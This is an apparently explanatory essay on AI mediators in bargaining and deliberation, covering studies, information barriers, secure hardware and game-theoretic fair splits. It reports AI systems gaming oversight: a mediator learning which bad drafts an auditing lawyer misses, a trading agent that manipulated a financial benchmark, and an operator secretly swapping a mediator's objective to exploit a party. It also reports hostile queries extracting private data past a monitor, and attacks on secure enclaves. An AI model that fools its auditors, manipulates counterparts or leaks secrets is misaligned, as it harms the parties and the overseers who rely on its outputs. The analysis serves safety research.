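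The procedure also doesn't give each member a veto. In the example above, S can win although two of the five members prefer T. Losing the vote did them little harm because the statements bound nobody, but a council that adopted the winning statement as policy would need some other protection for the minority. The results for minorities are fairly reassuring. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and the researchers estimated from the texts that the initial statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, which was more than their share of the group.

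In Tessler and colleagues' study, discussion through the machine raised a measure of agreement within groups by about eight percentage points, while groups that only read and rated each other's opinions showed no change. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population, opinion also moved in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, for example, rose from 39% to 51%. To test whether a slant in the machine caused these shifts, the researchers measured how often its statements favoured the proposal more than the group's median opinion did. Groups that saw more such statements were not significantly more likely to move towards the proposal.

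That is useful evidence against the simplest kind of bias, where the machine favours one side and people follow. It doesn't rule out a statement that takes a middle position but persuades through its emphasis or choice of reasons. All the assembly groups used the machine, so nobody knows how far they would have moved without it. The question deserves more work because *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that a social network can amplify the bias of an AI that rewrites what users say to each other.

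*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by Volpe that optimizing for consensus may conflict with free deliberation, since Habermas treated consensus as a precondition for discourse, not its goal. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. They don't claim that the machine can check facts, and ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement.

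### AI mediators in disputes

The Habermas Machine's participants had no money or property to divide. Three studies published in 2026 come closer to bargaining, but none tested whether the mediator steered the parties or whether one side gained more from its help.

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, with the language model GPT-4o as the buyer. The two sides argued about a refund, the bad reviews they had written of each other, and apologies. Each seller divided 100 points among these issues to show how much each mattered, and the buyer's points were fixed in advance. GPT-5 mediated some disputes, with a smaller model controlling when it sent messages. An untrained person mediated others, and the rest had no mediator. Both kinds of mediator had access to both sides'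 preferences, which raises the question of what a mediator should know.

A mediator could step in after every message from a disputant. On average, the AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of these opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. A trade-off might be a brief apology from the buyer in exchange for store credit and a corrected review. The AI intervened 7.1 times per dispute and the humans 6.2 times, so speaking more often doesn't explain most of the gap. Sellers' messages also showed less negative emotion after the AI intervened, with the average score falling from 0.24 to 0.18.

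The evidence on outcomes is weaker. Someone walked away from 47% of disputes with the AI, 54% without a mediator and 58% with a human mediator, but the differences weren't statistically significant. When the two sides cared about different issues, and so had more to gain from trading, the AI seemed to help them earn more points together than the human mediators did, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

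Hale and Gratch also analysed each side's points separately. The AI's advantage in disputes with more to trade was statistically significant for sellers but not for buyers. This doesn't show that the AI favoured sellers, because the study didn't test the difference between the two effects, and the effect for buyers was in the same direction.

The experiment also couldn't test whether a veto protects parties from deals worse than walking away, because walking away scored zero and no agreement could score less. About half of the disputes still ended without a deal. The parties in this experiment erred by refusing offers that would have earned them points, and a veto doesn't prevent that mistake.

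In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) studied the private conversation in which a mediator prepares one party before talks begin. Their system uses separate GPT-4o modules to predict the person's preferences, hold the conversation, check each reply before sending it, and write a summary for a human mediator. In the first of two experiments, 38 students prepared for a dispute between roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours, 20 with the AI and 18 with professional mediators. Trust in the mediator rose by similar amounts in both groups. The AI estimated participants' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 against 0.95 for the professionals.

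No negotiation followed, so there were no gains to compare. The nearest thing to evidence of steering is that participants changed how important they considered the issues. Their average rating on five-point scales rose by 0.20 after they talked to the AI and fell by 0.36 after they talked to a human. Bergen and Kraus suspect that the AI entrenched people by agreeing with them too much, as 37% of its messages contained affirmation, compared with 19% of the professionals' messages. Changes to the prompts cut the AI's share to 17% in the second experiment. The samples are small, but the result matters for the veto. A party decides what to refuse by how much it cares about each issue, so a mediator that changes those priorities also changes which deals the party will accept.

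The third study, *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2026), used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to simulate all the parties in six cases from Harvard negotiation courses. Another language model scored how far the parties agreed as the talks went on. With competitive parties, agreement rose by 6.8 percentage points without a mediator, 7.0 with a basic AI mediator, and 10.7 with one designed to spot emotional and communication problems. With parties who avoided conflict, the mediators seemed to hinder agreement, which rose by 17.5 points without one but by only 14.3 with the basic mediator and 13.3 with the other. The score rises when parties converge, even if one has given in, so it doesn't measure who gained. Liu and colleagues leave fairness between participants as an open problem.

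The newer mediators in *ProMediate* and the jersey dispute already have more freedom than the Habermas Machine, because they decide when to intervene, while it produced statements only at fixed points in the procedure. *Habermolt* (2026) goes further by having AI representatives deliberate for the participants. It argues, much as Gwern does about speed, that AI has made the mediator faster but people must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so their attention limits how much they can take part. If such a representative could also accept a deal, the veto would protect a person only to the extent that the representative judged offers well for them.

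## The case for keeping each party's model from the other

A party usually has to know something about someone to exploit them. In the contract game, a planner working for A hides the fee only if it predicts that B will sign without reading. Supporters of an information barrier conclude that a mediator should learn about both parties but not tell either what it has learned about the other. In their view, the parties can then be selfish and have capable AI advisers, as long as that information stays private.

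### What A loses by not knowing B's fallback

Suppose there is no mediator, and A can make B one final offer for dividing the 10. If A knows that B's fallback is 0, A can demand 9.9, and B still does better by accepting. Now suppose A knows only that B's fallback lies between 0 and 8, with every value equally likely. If A demands x, B accepts with probability (10 − x)/8, so A's expected gain over its own fallback is (x − 2)(10 − x)/8, which is highest at x = 6. A is as selfish as before, but its best demand now leaves B with 4, as in the Nash deal.

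Deals can also fail because A doesn't know B's fallback. B refuses A's offer whenever B's fallback is above 4, which happens half the time, even though some split would have suited both parties in every case. A mediator that knew both fallbacks could find those deals without making A better at exploiting B, as long as it kept the fallbacks secret.

The argument doesn't cover weaknesses that most people share, such as skimming contracts.

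### One mediator or two advisers

Designers can keep the model of each party from the other in two ways. One mediator can hold models of both parties and share only its proposals with them. Alternatively, each party can have its own AI, which holds a model of what its client wants but no model of the other side.

A single mediator finds trades more easily than separate AIs do. In the brand-name example, it gives the brand to B because it knows that B values it at 4 and A values it at 1. An AI that knows only A's values can't tell whether to ask for the brand or offer it. It has to find out by making offers, and each offer reveals something about A. Separate AIs have the advantage that no single system holds both parties' secrets, so a thief or a dishonest operator has to get into two systems to obtain both. But an AI working for A has a reason to build a model of B from B's offers, and withholding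 B's files doesn't prevent that.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* combines the two designs. Each party confides in an AI delegate, and the delegates communicate through a neutral mediator that can receive private information without passing it on. The mediator looks for deals that every party would like, and each delegate brings its client a proposal with an analysis of the trade-offs. The delegates also choose negotiating strategies for their clients, so they would probably need some model of the other side.

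Forethought concedes that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations doesn't exist yet, and suggests starting with questions such as what temperature to keep an office. It also warns that confidential coordination could help companies fix prices or plotters prepare a coup. A barrier that keeps one party's secrets from the other may also prevent outsiders from learning about a deal that would harm them.

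### How a mediator can hide weakness

Secrecy can also prevent war, according to a model in *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015). In the model, two countries dispute something valuable, and war would destroy part of its value. Each country knows whether it is strong or weak, but not whether the other is.

Suppose the prize is worth 10 and war shrinks it to 7. A strong country takes all 7 from a weak one, while two equal countries expect 3.5 each. If each country has an even chance of being strong, a strong one expects 5.25 from fighting, so it would refuse an equal split. The best mediator for these numbers asks each country for its strength in private and then follows this plan:

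| Private reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes (5, 5) |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 7 for the strong country and 3 for the weak one with probability 0.625, otherwise (5, 5) |
| Both strong | Proposes (5, 5) half the time, otherwise quits, and the countries fight |

Because the mediator might quit, a weak country gains nothing by claiming to be strong. It expects 4.375 whether it lies or tells the truth.

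The equal splits in the middle row keep a strong country from learning whether its opponent is weak. When a strong country receives the proposal (5, 5), the chance that its opponent is weak is 3/7. Fighting would therefore bring 3/7 × 7 + 4/7 × 3.5 = 5 on average, so the country has no reason to refuse. If it knew that its opponent was weak, it would fight, because fighting would bring 7.

An arbitrator, who can enforce a decision, would give a strong country 6.25 against a weak one. A mediator can't propose 6.25, because that would reveal that the opponent is weak, and the strong country would fight. But the mediator can propose 7 in some cases and 5 in others, in the proportions above, which also averages 6.25. War therefore breaks out 12.5% of the time with either an arbitrator or a mediator, and Hörner and colleagues prove that the two are equally effective throughout their model. If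 the countries instead tell each other their strength directly, nobody can hide a weak country's answer. Lying becomes more tempting, and deterring it takes more fights between strong countries, which raises the chance of war to 20% in this example.

The mediator must be able to commit to quitting, even when a deal is still possible. The result also depends on what kind of information is secret. A country's strength affects what its opponent would get from a war, whereas A's fallback of 2 does not affect what B gets if talks fail. Hörner and colleagues note that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage for confidential mediation when countries hide only their own costs of war, which is closer to the case of A and B. The theorem therefore supports a barrier more strongly in a lawsuit, where one side's evidence affects what the other can win, than in an ordinary business deal.

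In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested a simplified version with human subjects. A computer mediator followed the optimal plan, which the subjects knew. They admitted weakness more often to the mediator than to each other, but peace was no more frequent with the mediator.

The plan is fragile, as the numbers above show. A strong country facing the proposal (5, 5) is indifferent between accepting and fighting. If even a few weak countries claim to be strong, the chance that a strong country's opponent is weak rises above 3/7, and fighting becomes the better choice. The subjects didn't behave erratically, and two thirds of the weaker ones lost no more than 5% through their choices, but their small departures from the plan were enough to cancel the mediator's advantage.

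### Blind bidding

A much simpler barrier needs no model of either party. In *Settlement Escrows*, Gertner and Miller (1994) proposed that the two sides of a lawsuit send secret offers to an agent, such as a court clerk. If the defendant offers more than the plaintiff demands, the case settles at the midpoint. Otherwise the agent says nothing, not even that somebody made an offer.

In the split of 10, the least A will accept is 2, and the most B will leave to A is 10. If both send these limits honestly, the midpoint gives A a share of 6, which is the Nash deal. The agent needs only these two numbers to find it, though either party might do better by sending a false limit.

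Keeping offers secret makes it safer for a party to make a reasonable one. An insurer that openly makes a high early offer gives the claimant a baseline for later talks, as infolaw's *Smart settlement* explains, but if a blind offer fails, the claimant doesn't learn the amount. Using blind offers to test the other side's limit is also risky, because an offer that crosses the limit settles the case, which is too late for the information to be useful in that dispute.

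Some information still gets out. Gertner and Miller point out that if a defendant offers enough to settle with any weak plaintiff and then hears nothing, the defendant can infer that the plaintiff's case is strong. A defendant who made no serious offer learns nothing from the silence.

Some online services also settle disputes when the demand slightly exceeds the offer. Gabuthy and Marchand (2004), in *Does Resorting to Online Dispute Resolution Promote Agreements?*, studied a rule that accepts demands up to 30% above the defendant's offer and splits the difference. An offer of 100 and a demand of 120 would settle at 110. In their model, the defendant does best without this tolerance by offering the most it would pay, because the settlement equals the plaintiff's demand. With the tolerance, the best offer falls to 79% of that maximum, which cancels almost all the tolerance's benefit. In their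 experiment, the tolerance also made bids more aggressive and didn't promote agreement.

### Language models in secure hardware

Comparing bids works when the parties are negotiating a single sum, but a contract with hundreds of clauses needs a mediator that can read it. The parties then have to trust whoever runs the mediator, unless the hardware can make that trust unnecessary.

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that is meant to keep even the computer's owner from reading its contents. It can also prove which program it is running, a process called attestation. The hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the program, and signs it with a built-in key. The signature also covers a fresh random number from the person checking, so nobody can reuse an old proof. B can then check whether the fingerprint matches the program both parties approved.

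*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model as the trusted third party. The parties agree on the model, its instructions, and the inputs and outputs it may use, and the model keeps no memory afterwards. Two millionaires could learn who is richer from a model that can answer only "first" or "second". The advantage is that the parties rely on the model's limits rather than a person's honesty, but the paper acknowledges that this replaces one trusted party with another and that its guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography.

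*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) puts the barrier around both agents instead of between them. It considers an inventor who can't sell an idea without describing it, but who fears that a buyer will then use it without paying. Each side sends an AI agent into the secure hardware, where the inventor's agent can reveal everything to the buyer's. If they agree, the hardware releases the invention and the payment, and if not, it deletes the whole session. The agents divide the value by Nash's rule. If the invention is worth 10 and would earn the inventor 2 without a deal, the inventor gets 6 and the buyer 4, as in the split between A and B.

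Stephenson and colleagues allow for imperfect hardware by dividing the secret among several providers, so that a certain number must collude to steal it. The secret is safe if its value is below a threshold that depends on the penalty for getting caught. Their final formula assumes that one detection is enough to punish the group. If three providers must collude and each breach has an even chance of detection, it gives a threshold of 21 times the penalty. An earlier line of the derivation instead uses the chance of detecting all three, which would put the threshold at less than half the penalty.

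AI agents also have to respond sensibly to proof that they are running in secure hardware. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models play an inventor's agent and scored how much each disclosed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the agents learned that they were not in secure hardware, and 0.45 when they received a message that they were. Adding a successful attestation raised it only to 0.47, while a failed one cut it to 0.09. No secure hardware was involved, so the agents disclosed almost as much after a false assurance as after an apparent proof, which a dishonest operator could exploit.

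Secure hardware doesn't control what the model says, either. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) presents a system in which several parties submit private lists and learn only which categories the lists share. With the hardware alone, hostile queries got three models to reveal private items in 49% to 100% of their outputs. Retraining the models to resist such queries and adding a monitor to remove leaks reduced the rate to between 2% and 4%. However, the test for paraphrased leaks used the same kind of language model as the monitor, so both may miss the same leaks.

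The hardware has its own weaknesses. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, a cheap, three-minute attack that defeats the latest protections from all three chipmakers. The attacker needs control of the operating system and has to insert a small device between a memory chip and its slot. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports another attack that uses such a device to feed old encrypted data back to the processor. Both attacks are most practical for whoever has the machine, so neither A nor B should host the mediator.

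A remote attacker may also be able to redirect a connection to a compromised machine after the user has verified a genuine one. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the proof to the connection, and none prevented such redirection, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

### What B can infer from the deal

Even perfect hardware has to release the proposal, which can reveal a party's private fallback. Suppose the mediator proposes 6 for A and 4 for B. B knows that the total is 10, that its own fallback is 0, and that the mediator maximizes the Nash product. A's share under that rule is (10 + a − b)/2, where a and b are the fallbacks of A and B, so B can work out that a = 2 × 6 − 10 + 0 = 2. A monitor that searches the proposal for private facts would miss this leak, because the proposal never states A's fallback.

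If both parties accept, B has learned this too late to use it in the current deal, though it may help in the next one. If B can refuse and keep talking, it can demand 7.9, knowing that A would still do better by accepting. Two of the restrictions therefore conflict, because letting talks continue after a refusal makes the veto protect the parties better but makes the barrier protect them less.

A deal over several issues can hide more. When B gets the brand and A gets 8 of the 10, A can infer only that B's value for the brand is 4 more than B's fallback. B might value the brand at 4 and have a fallback of 0, or value it at 6 and have a fallback of 2. But B knows its own value for the brand, so it can work out that A's fallback is 2.

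The mediator could make its proposals coarser. Suppose it may propose only (2, 8), (5, 5) or (8, 2), and picks the acceptable one with the largest Nash product. It now proposes (5, 5), from which B learns only that A's fallback is at most 3. This secrecy leaves A with 5 instead of 6. Parties with fallbacks of 6 and 3 would get no deal, because each permitted split leaves one of them below its fallback, even though both would gain from (6.5, 3.5).

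Random noise has a similar drawback. If the mediator adds a random amount between −1 and 1 to A's share, B can infer from a proposal of (6, 4) only that A's fallback is between 0 and 4. A and B each gain 4 from the exact Nash deal, so the noise never makes either refuse. The parties with fallbacks of 6 and 3 gain only 0.5 each, so if every amount is equally likely, the noise makes one of them refuse half the time. The mediator must also reuse the same noise when someone asks for another proposal, or the parties could average it away.

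Noise seems the better remedy when the parties have plenty to gain from a deal, since it prevents few deals, and those are worth little. But it hides A's fallback only partly. If the parties negotiate every month and their fallbacks change slowly, B can average over many deals and will eventually work out A's fallback.

### What the mediator still knows

The barrier limits what A and B learn about each other, but a single mediator still holds both models. If somebody changes the mediator's objective from the Nash product to A's share, it can propose (9.9, 0.1) immediately, because its model of B includes B's fallback of 0. Without the mediator, A would have been unsure of B's fallback and asked for 6. A mediator with a bad objective is therefore more dangerous to B than a selfish opponent who can't see B's model.

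Attestation lets B check that the program running is the one with the approved score, which makes it harder for an operator to change the score in secret. Such checks may become routine. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation* that AMD, Intel, Microsoft and others have developed a common standard for them.

However, a fingerprint identifies a neural network but doesn't show how it will behave. If the approved model tends to favour the party that writes more fluently, attestation will confirm that the parties are using that model but won't reveal the bias. Deleting the mediator's memory afterwards protects the parties' secrets from later theft, but the mediator has already used them to choose the deal. Giving each party a separate AI would avoid holding models of both parties in one place, but might miss trades like the one over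 the brand. A mediator that modelled neither party would have no such secrets to misuse, but it would still need to find deals worth accepting.

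## The case that modelling a counterpart is already adversarial planning

Even a mediator that keeps every secret has to predict what the parties will accept. The case against all three restrictions is that the danger comes from this prediction and the search that uses it, whatever the mediator is scored on. A planner that knows how B will respond to every possible offer can already outmanoeuvre B, and the score only determines whether it does.

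### One search with two scores

Let p be a proposal and r(p) the response that the planner predicts. Cooperative and adversarial planners then solve almost the same problem:

- The cooperative planner chooses p to maximize W(p, r(p)), where W is a cooperative objective such as the Nash product.
- The adversarial planner chooses p to maximize u(p, r(p)), where u is what one party gets.

The mediator's score in the case for a cooperative objective left out r. That works if the parties accept every deal that beats their fallbacks and refuse all others. But people sometimes turn down good deals and sign bad ones, so a mediator has to predict what they will do with each proposal.

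In the split of 10, p can stand for A's share. Suppose the planner predicts that each party will accept anything better than its fallback, and it tries every split in steps of 0.1. Five of the results are:

| A's share p | Predicted response | Nash product W | What A gets, u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Both accept | 15 | 5 |
| 6 | Both accept | 16 | 6 |
| 8 | Both accept | 12 | 8 |
| 9.9 | Both accept | 0.79 | 9.9 |
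| 10 | B refuses | 0 | 2 |

The first two columns are the same for both planners. The search ends at (6, 4) when the score is W and at (9.9, 0.1) when it is u, and smaller steps would bring the second result closer to (10, 0). Before choosing (6, 4), the cooperative planner has already predicted that B would accept an offer of 0.1, and it rejects that offer only because the Nash product is low.

A mediator could skip the search and calculate the Nash deal from the two fallbacks, without considering 9.9. But it would still have to know that B's fallback is 0, and an adversary needs only that fact to work out how far it can push B.

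### A warning about human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) made a general argument against building AI around models of people. They were writing about artificial general intelligence, but most of their reasons also apply to a mediator.

The term "human models" here covers what a system learns from people's stated preferences, behaviour or approval, as well as models that imitate other aspects of human thinking. Such models capture the judgments people make with limited time and information, which may differ from what they would want on reflection.

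One of their concerns is that an AI's models of humans make audits of it less independent. Their example is an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. Its engineers first run it on invented city data, and it produces sensible-looking designs supported by arguments and statistics. If the AI has learned about transport but not about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it has also learned what people approve of, the design may only look good, and the engineers can check it only with the same human judgement that the AI has learned to predict.

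The same would happen if B hired a lawyer to check the drafts of a mediator that aims for approval. Suppose half the drafts are good for B, and the lawyer approves 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Then 82% of the approved drafts are good. Now suppose the mediator learns what this lawyer tends to miss, and the lawyer approves 80% of its bad drafts. Then only 53% of the approved drafts are good, even though the lawyer is as careful as before.

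Leaving out human models doesn't fully remove this problem. Engineers who keep repairing a system until it passes their audit may produce one that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this less worrying because it happens only when engineers revise the system, whereas a system with a human model can favour approval every time it searches. They compare it to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject, so that the student's marks become a worse guide to what the student knows as they go up.

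Modelling humans also makes software errors more dangerous. Engineers may accidentally build something slightly different from what they designed, so systems close to the intended design must also be safe. With the wrong sign on its objective, a system meant to solve puzzles will avoid solving them, but one meant to satisfy human preferences will aim for what people least want. A mediator with the wrong sign in front of the Nash product would use its knowledge of A and B to make the talks fail, though their vetoes would still protect their fallbacks.

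If a system is poorly secured and cares about people's values, outsiders can also try to control it by threatening what those people value.

The argument closest to the two formulas concerns manipulation. A good psychological model helps a system predict which mistakes people will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react to its actions. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a system that models people accurately needs few changes to manipulate them.

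"Close" could also mean that an inspector would struggle to tell the two planners apart. An inspector who sees a planner predict that B would accept 0.1 can't tell from this what the planner is for, because both planners make that prediction. The inspector has to find the planner's score. That is easy in a short program, but it may be very hard in a neural network that learned to negotiate without anyone writing the score as a separate part. This kind of closeness matters even if cooperative systems rarely turn adversarial by accident.

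Kumar and Garrabrant also raise two worries that are more speculative. A very detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that predicts goal-directed people might develop goal-directed parts of its own. They think human models make the second problem only slightly more likely.

They also admit that human models are hard to avoid. People struggle to specify what they want, and a model of them can fill in what they leave out. A transit system is for people, so an AI would probably have to learn something about them to design one, and even abstract puzzles contain a little information about whoever wrote them. An AI that only proves theorems might be safe, but it's unclear how anyone would use it to bring about a better future. They advise deciding early whether to model people at all, because a project that does so should do it very well. They don't consider the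 case decisive, but they want more research on systems that don't need human models.

A mediator seems to be among the hardest systems to build that way, since whether a deal is good depends on what A and B want. One of their suggestions is to train AI in computer-generated worlds instead of on human text and video, but a mediator built on an existing language model has already been trained on human text. Keeping information about people from a mediator can also make the mediator harder to correct. When group members criticized the Habermas Machine's drafts, it produced better statements, but the criticism also gave it information about what each member would object to.

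### Dual use in cooperative AI

Researchers who want AI to cooperate better accept much of this argument, but Dafoe and colleagues show why an agent needs to understand others even when nobody is trying to exploit anyone. In one of their games, two researchers each choose a problem to work on. Both want to collaborate, and one also strongly prefers a particular problem. If the other doesn't know this, they may choose different problems and both lose, but knowing the preference is enough to prevent that.

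When interests partly conflict, an agent also has to learn to send messages that others will take as honest and to notice when others are lying. The same two skills help someone who makes threats or tells lies.

Dafoe and colleagues still hypothesise that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. They argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train and end up about evenly matched, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They also point out that larger cooperative groups, from multicellular organisms to modern states, seem to have done better than smaller, rivalrous ones.

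This is less reassuring about mediators, because coercive skills cancel out only if both sides have them, and a mediator may understand A and B far better than they understand it. If the mediator's score changes, neither party has a matching skill to defend itself with.

In its course unit on backfire risks, the Cooperative AI Foundation lists theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and feel, among the dual-use skills. It warns that a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers didn't intend, would be much more dangerous if it were good at influencing others. The foundation considers this a good reason to be very careful about advancing such abilities before researchers know how to align AI.

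The unit also explains why it is hard to develop the safer skills first. Ideally, seat belts would have come before fast cars, but the need for them might have been hard to foresee before the first accidents. In practice, people in the field often consider the risks each time they choose a research direction or decide whether to publish. That may catch obviously dangerous projects, but it gives little guidance on research into predicting what people will accept, which both a mediator and a manipulator could use.

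Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that AI could help the parties to a conflict by searching through more possible settlements, monitoring agreements or mediating, but that their selfish interests also give them a reason to use it against each other. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that share a goal to coordinate better as AI improves at communicating and reasoning about others, but they warn that better AI may make the outcome worse when the agents' goals differ.

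Even some of the remedies Hammond and colleagues discuss show how much the two uses overlap. One is information design, or choosing what to reveal in order to influence what others do. A mediator could use it to help two wary parties trust each other, and a salesman could use it to hide a defect. Hammond and colleagues also describe a trading agent that researchers trained to maximize profit, which learned to manipulate a financial benchmark and so mislead others about the state of the market. The agent was rewarded for its own profit, so this doesn't show that a cooperative agent would have learned to do the same.

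### A weak claim and a strong one

The weaker of the two conclusions this argument could support is that cooperative and adversarial planners share parts, such as the search through proposals and the prediction of responses. The two formulas are enough to show this, and Dafoe, Hammond and their colleagues say much the same about cooperative skills in general.

The strong claim is that a good mediator already has all the skill needed to outmanoeuvre people. If someone replaced W with u, the mediator would exploit B as well as a planner built for that purpose.

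If only the weak claim is true, an operator who secretly changes the score may get a clumsy adversary that asks for too much and doesn't notice when B is careless. Improving it would take more data and training, which would give others a chance to discover the change. If the strong claim is true, the operator gets an expert adversary immediately.

Supporters of the strong claim can argue that people most need a mediator when they aren't acting in their own interest, as when disputants in the jersey experiment walked away from deals that would have earned them points. To prevent that, a mediator may have to learn what offends each party, what each has misunderstood and when each is ready to concede.

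An adversary would want to know the same things about a counterpart as a mediator does. Suppose a mediator learns that a seller cares more about getting an apology than about money. If it is scored on a cooperative objective, it proposes that the buyer apologize and the two share the cost of the refund, but if it is scored on the buyer's gain, it proposes a warmer apology and a full refund.

### Fair offers need less knowledge

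Defenders of cooperative planners can reply that predicting whether someone will accept a fair offer takes a narrower model than finding that person's weaknesses. The split of 10 gives this some support. Suppose the planner believes B's fallback is 0 when it is really 1. A mediator proposes (6, 4) and B accepts. The true Nash product is 4 × 3 = 12, only 2% below the best possible, 12.25. An adversary with the same false belief proposes (9.9, 0.1), and B refuses. A is left with its fallback of 2, although B would have accepted an offer that gave A 8.9.

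A fair offer is usually well inside the range that B accepts, so it still works if the mediator is somewhat wrong about where the range ends. The greediest offer is right at the edge, where a small error can ruin the deal.

But an adversary can also allow for error. If it knows only that B's fallback is between 0 and 1, it can propose (8.9, 1.1), which B will always accept. A rough model is therefore enough to take most of the surplus, at least when the parties are dividing a single sum. The reply doesn't refute the strong claim for this kind of bargaining.

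It works better when exploitation depends on B's mistakes. A mediator in the contract game can do its job without knowing how B treats small print, so if someone scored it on A's share instead, it would have to guess whether the hidden fee would work. A mediator that has learned only from people's responses to reasonable proposals will also have seen few traps, so it may be bad at predicting how people respond to them.

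This defence is weaker for a mediator built on a language model, which has learned from its training text that people skim contracts, give in when they are tired and respond to flattery. Such a mediator might have the full adversarial skill even if mediation doesn't require it. Because the skill would come from general training, designers couldn't remove it just by giving the mediator a narrower task.

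The weak claim therefore seems clearly true. The strong claim is plausible for simple bargaining over a known surplus, but unproven for disputes where an adversary would have to find and exploit a particular person's mistakes.

### Evidence that would decide between them

Observing how a mediator behaves can't settle the question, because the mediator may have a skill it doesn't use. In its call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for measures that separate desirable from undesirable uses of a capability, and for research on how far beneficial skills can advance ahead of harmful ones. It has also funded a project by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University to develop practical ways of measuring coercive capabilities in AI.

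Researchers could test the strong claim by replacing a mediator's W with u, changing nothing else, and comparing the converted mediator with a planner that had the same data and computing power but was built to maximize u from the start. In the split of 10, the mediator originally gets 6 for A, and an ideal adversary gets 9.9. If the converted mediator gets 9.8, it already had almost all the skill, whereas a result of 7 would mean it had about a quarter. The test would have to include disputes in which people misread offers or lose their temper, because dividing a known sum is too easy. Experiments that convert or retrain cooperative agents come close to this design.

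Results alone might still mislead, since a system can do well against one kind of opponent by following a fixed strategy, without modelling anyone. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) therefore treats opponent modelling in language models as something to diagnose separately from winning. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) uses a multi-step persuasion task to test whether models can plan how to influence another's mind. A mediator that predicted people's responses to fair offers well but did badly at such persuasion would support the view that mediation needs only a narrow model.

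Researchers could also remove what a mediator knows about people's mistakes and see whether the parties reach fewer good deals. If the parties do just as well, designers can leave that knowledge out, provided they can find a way to do so. Otherwise, the parties will have to choose between a mediator that can settle fewer disputes and one that knows how to exploit them.

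## Does finding a fair deal require working out the conflict first?

Splitting the 10 is easy for a mediator because the fallbacks, 2 for A and 0 for B, are fixed numbers it can look up. In most serious disputes, what each party gets without a deal depends on what both do once talks fail. One may sue, and the other may try to take the first party's customers. If the mediator can't tell which deal is fair until it knows how that conflict would go, it has to plan a conflict between the parties even though its objective is cooperative.

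### Three fair splits of the same 10

Suppose that if talks fail, A and B can each either wait, which means carrying on as before, or press, for instance by suing the other side.

| | B waits | B presses |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 0, B gets 1 |
| A presses | A gets 1, B gets −3 | A gets −1, B gets −2 |

If A presses, A loses 1 and B loses 3, whatever B does. If B presses, B gains 1 and A loses 2, whatever A does.

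The project still yields 10, so a mediator that maximizes the Nash product gives A a payoff of (10 + a − b)/2, where a and b are the parties' fallbacks. The simplest choice is to take the fallbacks from the status quo, in which both parties wait. They are then 2 and 0, and the deal is (6, 4), as before.

B could object that it has no reason to wait, since pressing always gains it 1. Pressing always costs A 1, so if talks failed, B would press and A would wait. This is an equilibrium, because each party's action is a best response to the other's. The fallbacks become 0 for A and 1 for B, so A gets (10 + 0 − 1)/2 = 4.5 and B gets 5.5.

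A could answer by committing, before the talks, to press if they fail. That would cost A 1 but B 3, so the difference between their fallbacks would move by 2 in A's favour, and A's share of the deal would rise by 1. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his bargaining solution to disputes in which the parties can make such threats. Only the difference a − b affects the deal here, so we can find the best threats by subtracting B's payoff from A's in each cell:

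| a − b | B waits | B presses |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 2 | −1 |
| A presses | 4 | 1 |

A wants this number to be high and B wants it to be low, so choosing threats is a zero-sum game. Pressing is better for A in both columns and for B in both rows, so both choose to press. The value of the game, which is the result when both sides play as well as possible, is 1. A gets (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 and B gets (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5. They sign that deal, so neither has to carry out its threat.

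| Source of the fallbacks | If talks fail | Fallbacks | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Both wait | (2, 0) | (6, 4) |
| Equilibrium play | A waits, B presses | (0, 1) | (4.5, 5.5) |
| Nash's threats | Both press | (−1, −2) | (5.5, 4.5) |

Each of the three deals gives the two parties equal gains over their fallbacks, so each is fair by Nash's standard. But A does best if the mediator uses the status quo as the fallback, and B does best if it uses equilibrium play. The parties therefore have 1.5 at stake in the choice of fallback alone.

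### How much of the fight the mediator has to plan

The mediator needs only the top-left cell of the payoff table to propose the status quo deal. It has to know what A and B are getting now, but it doesn't need a model of how either would behave in a fight.

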